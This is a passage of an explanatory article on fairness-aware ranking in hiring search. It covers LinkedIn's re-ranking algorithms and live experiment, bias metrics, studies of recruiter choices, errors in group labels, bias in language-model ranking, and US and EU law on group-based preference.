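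Proportional exposure is as vulnerable to biased scores as utility is. In the six-item example, the observed scores average 8.5 for unprotected items and 5.5 for protected ones, so each protected item would be due about 65% as much exposure as an unprotected one. With the true values, it would be due 108% as much. Biega and colleagues assume that scores are proportional to true relevance, and suggest equal attention when people suspect a bias they can't correct.

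People who prefer to count places can reply that attention is hard to measure. In the table, the protected group's exposure in the last list falls from 35% to 22% when the weights change, while its count stays at five. Attention also depends on more than position. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) points out that items that stand out visually attract more of it.

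Exposure rules also let lower places make up for higher ones. The list NNNPPPPPPP gives the protected group (P) 53% of the exposure under DCG weights, but a recruiter who reads three profiles sees none of its members. A minimum on every prefix prevents this and also protects exposure. If it requires half of each prefix, rounded down, the protected group gets at least about 45% of the exposure in the first ten places under the same weights. A quota for a whole block protects exposure only weakly.

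Neither approach guarantees that the people ranked will benefit. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fair ranking* that employers may still discriminate against candidates who get equal exposure.

### Who gains within the group

Quotas also do little for most members of the group they protect. If a pool includes thirty women and the top ten must include three, the same three women fill those places in every search as long as the scores stay the same. The quota doesn't put any of the other 27 in the top ten. Biega and colleagues object that group-based methods don't distinguish between members of a group. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that their group rules have a similar problem, since exposure still falls steeply from one member to the next.

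If the only goal is to raise latent utility, this isn't a flaw as long as the scores rank members of the group in the right order. The quota is meant to select the group's best members, not to help all of them equally. The objection is stronger when some members face more bias than others, because the quota then favours those whom the scores underrate least.

Celis and colleagues model bias against people who belong to several groups by multiplying the factors for each group. If being a woman and being black each reduce a score to 0.8 of its true value, a black woman's score is 0.64 of hers. A black woman with a true value of 10 then scores 6.4, while a white woman with a true value of 9 scores 7.2, so a place reserved for a woman goes to the white woman although the black woman's true value is higher. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for setting bounds directly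 on such intersections of groups. Lotteries can also spread places among people with similar scores, but they don't correct scores that are too low.

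## Re-ranking in hiring search

In 2018, LinkedIn began re-ranking the candidates in recruiters' search results. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the system and the live experiment that preceded its full release.

Each gender's target is its share of the candidates who match the search. If 30% of the matching candidates are women, the first i places must include between ⌊0.3·i⌋ and ⌈0.3·i⌉ women, for every i, and a similar rule applies to men. For example, there must be three women in the first ten places and seven or eight in the first 25. The LinkedIn team preferred this rule to a significance test like FA\*IR's partly because it is easier to explain. A recruiter who looks up the gender mix of a talent pool then sees the same mix at the top of the search results.

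### Four algorithms

DetGreedy fills the list from the top. If any groups would fall below their minimum at the next place, it adds the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring candidate from all groups still below their maximum. With two groups, DetGreedy is equivalent to the greedy algorithm of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, so no other list within the bounds has a higher DCG.

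With four or more groups, DetGreedy can get stuck:

| Group | Target share | Score of best candidate | Minimum in the first 3 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 40% | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 10% | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | 10% | 0.4 | 0 |

No group has a minimum in the first two places, so DetGreedy gives them to candidates from D and C, who have the highest scores. Groups A and B then each need a candidate in third place, but only one can go there. Geyik and colleagues prove that this conflict can't happen with three groups or fewer.

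DetCons and DetRelaxed avoid the problem by looking ahead. When no group needs the next place, they choose from the groups below their maximum the one whose minimum will rise soonest. Suppose three groups have targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, and the first nine places hold five, three and one of their members. The first group will need another member by place 11 and the third by place 14, so the tenth place goes to the first group, regardless of the scores. DetCons compares the exact points at which the minimums rise. DetRelaxed rounds them up to whole places and uses scores to break ties.

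Neither algorithm failed in simulations, but the LinkedIn team couldn't prove that they always work. Both always choose an eligible group with the earliest deadline, a method that Angel and colleagues had proved correct in 2009. The algorithms therefore meet every minimum and maximum unless a group runs out of members.

DetConstSort adds a candidate each time a group's minimum rises. It then moves that candidate up past lower-scoring ones, as long as this doesn't push any of them below the lowest place their own group's minimum allows. Geyik and colleagues prove that the algorithm meets the minimums for any number of groups, but it can exceed the maximums. For example, with targets of 50%, 25% and 25%, it can give the first two places to the largest group, even though that group's maximum in the top two is one.

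The team ran a million simulated ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy had the highest NDCG, but with four or more groups, it violated more of the minimum group counts as the number of groups grew. LinkedIn chose it for the live system, which grouped candidates by only two genders.

### Skew and divergence

The team's simplest measure of bias is skew:

Skew@k = ln(group's share of the top k / group's target share)

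If men have a 40% target but hold 20 of the first 100 places, their skew is ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69. The paper gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, and MaxSkew is the highest. A group with nobody in the top k has a skew of minus infinity, so the formula needs an adjustment in that case.

A second measure, NDKL, covers the whole list. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group shares in each prefix and the targets, then averages these values with DCG weights. Like Yang and Stoyanovich's rKL, it doesn't show which group is underrepresented. If there are two groups with equal targets, swapping their positions doesn't change the value.

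### The live experiment

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a random half of its Recruiter users, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands. The other half saw candidates in order of a score designed to predict successful hires. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* gives these results:

| Measure | Score order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
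| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | Baseline | Within 1%, no significant change |
| Messages that candidates accepted | Baseline | Within 1%, no significant change |

The worst-off gender went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. LinkedIn then extended the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

The 33% for the score order is surprisingly high. At a 50% target, the rule requires one woman and one man in each successive pair of places, and a random order meets it over ten places only 3% of the time. Many of the searches probably had few results, or results almost all of one gender.

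The message counts are good evidence that re-ranking didn't discourage recruiters. But they are totals for all candidates, so we can't tell from them whether women received more messages, let alone more jobs.

### What LinkedIn has said since

In August 2022, LinkedIn added "Diversity Nudges", as Thier (2022) reported in *Corporate America is still too male*. These alert recruiters when a search has an unbalanced gender mix and suggest other skills, locations or companies to include. A nudge can bring new candidates into the pool, which re-ranking can't.

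*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides the company's approach to fairness into "equal AI treatment" and "product equity". Equal treatment is the default for the model behind recruiter search. It requires predictive parity: candidates with the same score should be equally likely to turn out suitable, whatever their group. Product equity covers interventions that aim at equitable outcomes for particular groups.

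Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues include re-ranking among their examples of product equity. If a search finds 80 men and 20 women, re-ranking could put 16 men and four women on each of five pages. This rule applies to fixed blocks and is looser than the 2019 rule, because all four women could be at the bottom of the page. The paper presents re-ranking as an option, so it is unclear whether the 2018 system was still running.

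The outside audit by Behzad and colleagues used searches from early 2025. Besides the shortage of women on the first page, they found that average MinSkew was significantly worse than −0.011 in the top 25, 50, 75 and 100 places. That benchmark is too strict for short prefixes. With a target of 30% women, the best possible MinSkew for the top 25 is −0.029, reached with eight women and seventeen men. But women were still underrepresented at the top after the auditors subtracted the best possible skew at each place.

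Under the 2019 rule, the number of women in any prefix could never be a full person or more below their proportional share. LinkedIn may have changed the rule, or its gender labels may differ from the auditors'. The auditors also used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product that hides some candidates. They concluded that LinkedIn probably still applies some adjustment, because the gap shrank further down the list and the skew had dips and peaks at page boundaries.

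They also repeated searches over five days. Women dropped out of the top 25 and the top 50 more often than men, by about seven percentage points. A daily quota wouldn't prevent this, because one woman can replace another without changing the count.

### Whether employers choose differently

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested whether re-ranking affects who gets chosen. In the study, 1,079 American crowd workers acted as employers and picked four of ten candidates, in order of preference, for each of three jobs. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and the researchers picked searches in which most of the women ranked low. Participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, a random order or an order from DetGreedy with a 42% target for women.

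The re-ranked lists put the women second, fourth and sixth. LinkedIn's published version of DetGreedy would put them third, fifth and eighth with the same scores, so the experiment tested a somewhat stronger intervention.

| Women's share of choices | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
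| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Moving help, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking had a large effect on first choices but added only about three to five percentage points across all four choices. For moving help and shopping, a random order produced more than half of that smaller gain.

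The effect of re-ranking also depended on how the candidates' profiles compared. When the women's profiles resembled the men's, the women's share of choices for moving help rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. When the men had completed far more tasks, it rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In one set of candidates where the women had the better profiles, re-ranking slightly lowered their share of choices for event staffing, from 49.2% to 46.9%.

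All ten candidates fitted on one screen, so a low position hurt a candidate less than it would in a long search. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of 15 cents. Some participants corrected for gender themselves. In a sample of longer comments, about one in eight described trying to balance their choices.

A quota for the first ten places may cover little of what professional recruiters read. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency, where recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs and contacted 23 people per job.

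The study compared the candidates that recruiters at Jobindex found themselves with those an AI system recommended. The recommended candidates were less balanced by gender. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who reviewed the recommendations before searching. The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry or difficulty of the job, so differences between jobs could explain part of the result. The study didn't test a quota. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters.

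Kaya and Bogers also cite an earlier experiment in which gender-balanced lists reduced bias in some occupations but not in others where people had strong preferences. Recruiters may not notice an unbalanced list. In interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), none of the recruiters considered whether they could detect an unbalanced list on their own.

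### Missing and mistaken group labels

LinkedIn's 2018 system relied on inferred gender, but race is harder to infer. According to Behzad and colleagues, only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have reported their race. The researchers' software guessed gender from first names and agreed with human annotators 95% of the time, but for race, in four categories, the agreement was 65.5%.

A ranked list can meet a gender quota without including any women, even when 95% of the gender labels are correct. In an extreme case, there are 700 men and 300 women, and every man outscores every woman. If the labels are right for 95% of each group, 285 women and 35 men are labelled "woman", so the target is 32% and the top hundred needs 32 people with that label. The 35 mislabelled men score highest among them and fill all 32 places. The top hundred then has a measured skew of zero but includes no women.

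Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, combined DetConstSort with five methods of inferring demographics, using error rates from real datasets. Inference errors could unpredictably cancel the algorithm's guarantees, and they often harmed vulnerable groups. In a dataset of equestrians, re-ranking put Hispanic men at a disadvantage they did not have in the original ranking.

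To fix this, Mehrotra and Vishnoi propose replacing each label with the probability that the person belongs to the group. In their simulation, this gave fairer rankings than enforcing strict bounds on the wrong labels. But the probabilities have to be right for the people at the top of the list. In the extreme example, a probability based only on names would be far too high for the mislabelled men. In 2022, Patro and colleagues described the broader use of uncertain labels in fair ranking as an open question.

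*Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) takes another approach, adding random noise to the order, which needs no group labels. In its experiments, DetConstSort balanced a ranking by age and sex, but this offered no guarantee for a third attribute, housing. Noise can spread places more evenly among groups defined by attributes nobody recorded, but it can't guarantee any group a minimum.

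### Language models that rank applicants

Studies of language models in hiring have mostly measured bias or tried to improve matching. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found significant demographic biases in the models' output.

The largest dataset comes from a 2024 experiment by Wilson and Caliskan, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses. Wilson and Caliskan added 80 names, signalling black and white men and women, to otherwise anonymous résumés. Three models then scored 39,814 combinations of a job description and 80 equally qualified candidates. This design would suit a prefix test well, because differences in qualifications can't explain a group's shortfall, but they instead averaged their fairness measures by model and occupation.

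*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* tests a common type of system, in which a language model turns each résumé into a structured summary and a second program ranks the summaries by similarity to the job description. The test changes a candidate's apparent gender, age or other traits and records how far the candidate moves in the ranking. This can reveal bias against an individual even when the number of candidates from each group looks right.

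*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tests Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, on ranking freelancers three at a time. In a list of three, a 30% minimum for a group rounds down to zero places. *ConFit v3* (2026) trains language models to re-rank résumés to improve the match with the job, not to meet group targets.

Published evidence on how prefix or block quotas affect these rankings is hard to find, but the quotas would be easy to apply. DetGreedy works with any scores, and the methods that find the closest compliant ranking work even if a model gives only an order. The group labels would again have to come from applicants or be guessed.

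### Ordering candidates by group under US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies from discriminating by race, sex, religion or national origin. It protects men as well as women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs from majority groups don't need stronger evidence than other plaintiffs.

A 1991 amendment also forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter results by group on employment-related tests. Re-ranking changes the order of candidates but not their scores. If the ranking comes from a test, the amendment is a serious obstacle to re-ranking. It is unsettled whether a search ranking counts as a test.

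The main exception comes from *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). These decisions allow voluntary plans that address a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, if the plans are temporary and don't unnecessarily harm others. In *Johnson*, an agency promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75, treating her sex as one factor among several. Three justices dissented, and Justice Scalia argued that the decision turned a ban on discrimination into permission for it. The majority's decision had not been overruled when the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on such plans in June 2026.

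A rule that automatically re-ranks every search fits this exception poorly because it isn't tied to one employer's imbalance and has no end date. Defenders of the rule can argue that a search result is not a hiring decision and that correcting a proven error in a model gives nobody a preference. The opposing argument is that a man moved to the second page because of his sex has lost a real opportunity.

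It is also unclear how far these laws apply to platforms. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in 2024 allowed a claim against a maker of hiring software to proceed on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent, but rejected the argument that it was an employment agency.

A separate federal law on age discrimination protects workers aged 40 and over. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that employers may favour older workers over younger ones. Requiring a minimum number of candidates under 25, as in several of the FA\*IR experiments, could therefore break the law by moving older candidates down the ranking.

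Some companies use group data only to measure results. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* describes an audit from March 2026. The company's model receives no demographic data when it scores candidates. The audit compares outcomes afterwards, using candidates' self-reported demographic data.

### Positive action in the European Union

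EU law allows more room for positive action, but not for automatic preference at the point of hiring. Article 157(4) of the EU treaty lets member states give specific advantages to the under-represented sex, so what an employer may do also depends on national law. The Court of Justice has set the limits in a series of cases:

| Case | Rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Automatic priority for equally qualified women | Rejected |
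| *Marschall* (1997) | The same priority, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance | Allowed |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Guaranteed interviews for qualified women where women are under-represented | Allowed |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Priority for a sufficiently qualified candidate over a better-qualified one | Rejected |

Re-ranking doesn't exactly match any of these cases. If a search list is like an invitation to interview, *Badeck* supports a minimum number of women. If recruiters contact only the first few people, the list is closer to a selection decision, and moving a lower-scoring woman above a higher-scoring man starts to resemble *Abrahamsson*. A small gap in an unreliable score may not mean that the man is better qualified, which brings the case closer to *Marschall*, but *Marschall* requires an individual assessment, which DetGreedy doesn't make.

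EU data protection law gives data on ethnic origin special protection that it doesn't give to data on gender, so a quota by ethnicity would be harder for a platform to run than one by gender.

### A statistical trigger compared with a fixed quota

FA\*IR changes a list only when the protected group's shortfall is too large for chance to explain easily. A failed test doesn't give an American employer permission to re-rank, though requiring one makes FA\*IR look more like a response to discrimination than a fixed quota does. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a promotion exam because few minority candidates did well. The Supreme Court held that the city needed a strong basis in evidence that using the results would make it liable for discrimination, and that a statistical disparity alone was not enough.

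At FA\*IR's usual 10% level, one fair list in ten fails the test. A consistent shortfall over many searches would be much better evidence than a single failure, especially if an employer could trace it to a flaw in the scores. Re-ranking would still move individuals because of their group, as a fixed quota does. In the EU, a statistical trigger wouldn't satisfy *Marschall* either, because the priority is still automatic once a list fails the test.

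Simpler legal measures can also give a different result from the test. Under the American "80% rule", a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Kaya and Bogers warn that this is only a rule of thumb and may not apply in the EU. The XING search for "economist" put one of eleven women (9%) and nine of 29 men (31%) in the top ten. The women's rate is 29% of the men's, which fails the 80% rule, although the same top ten passes a test against the list's own pool.
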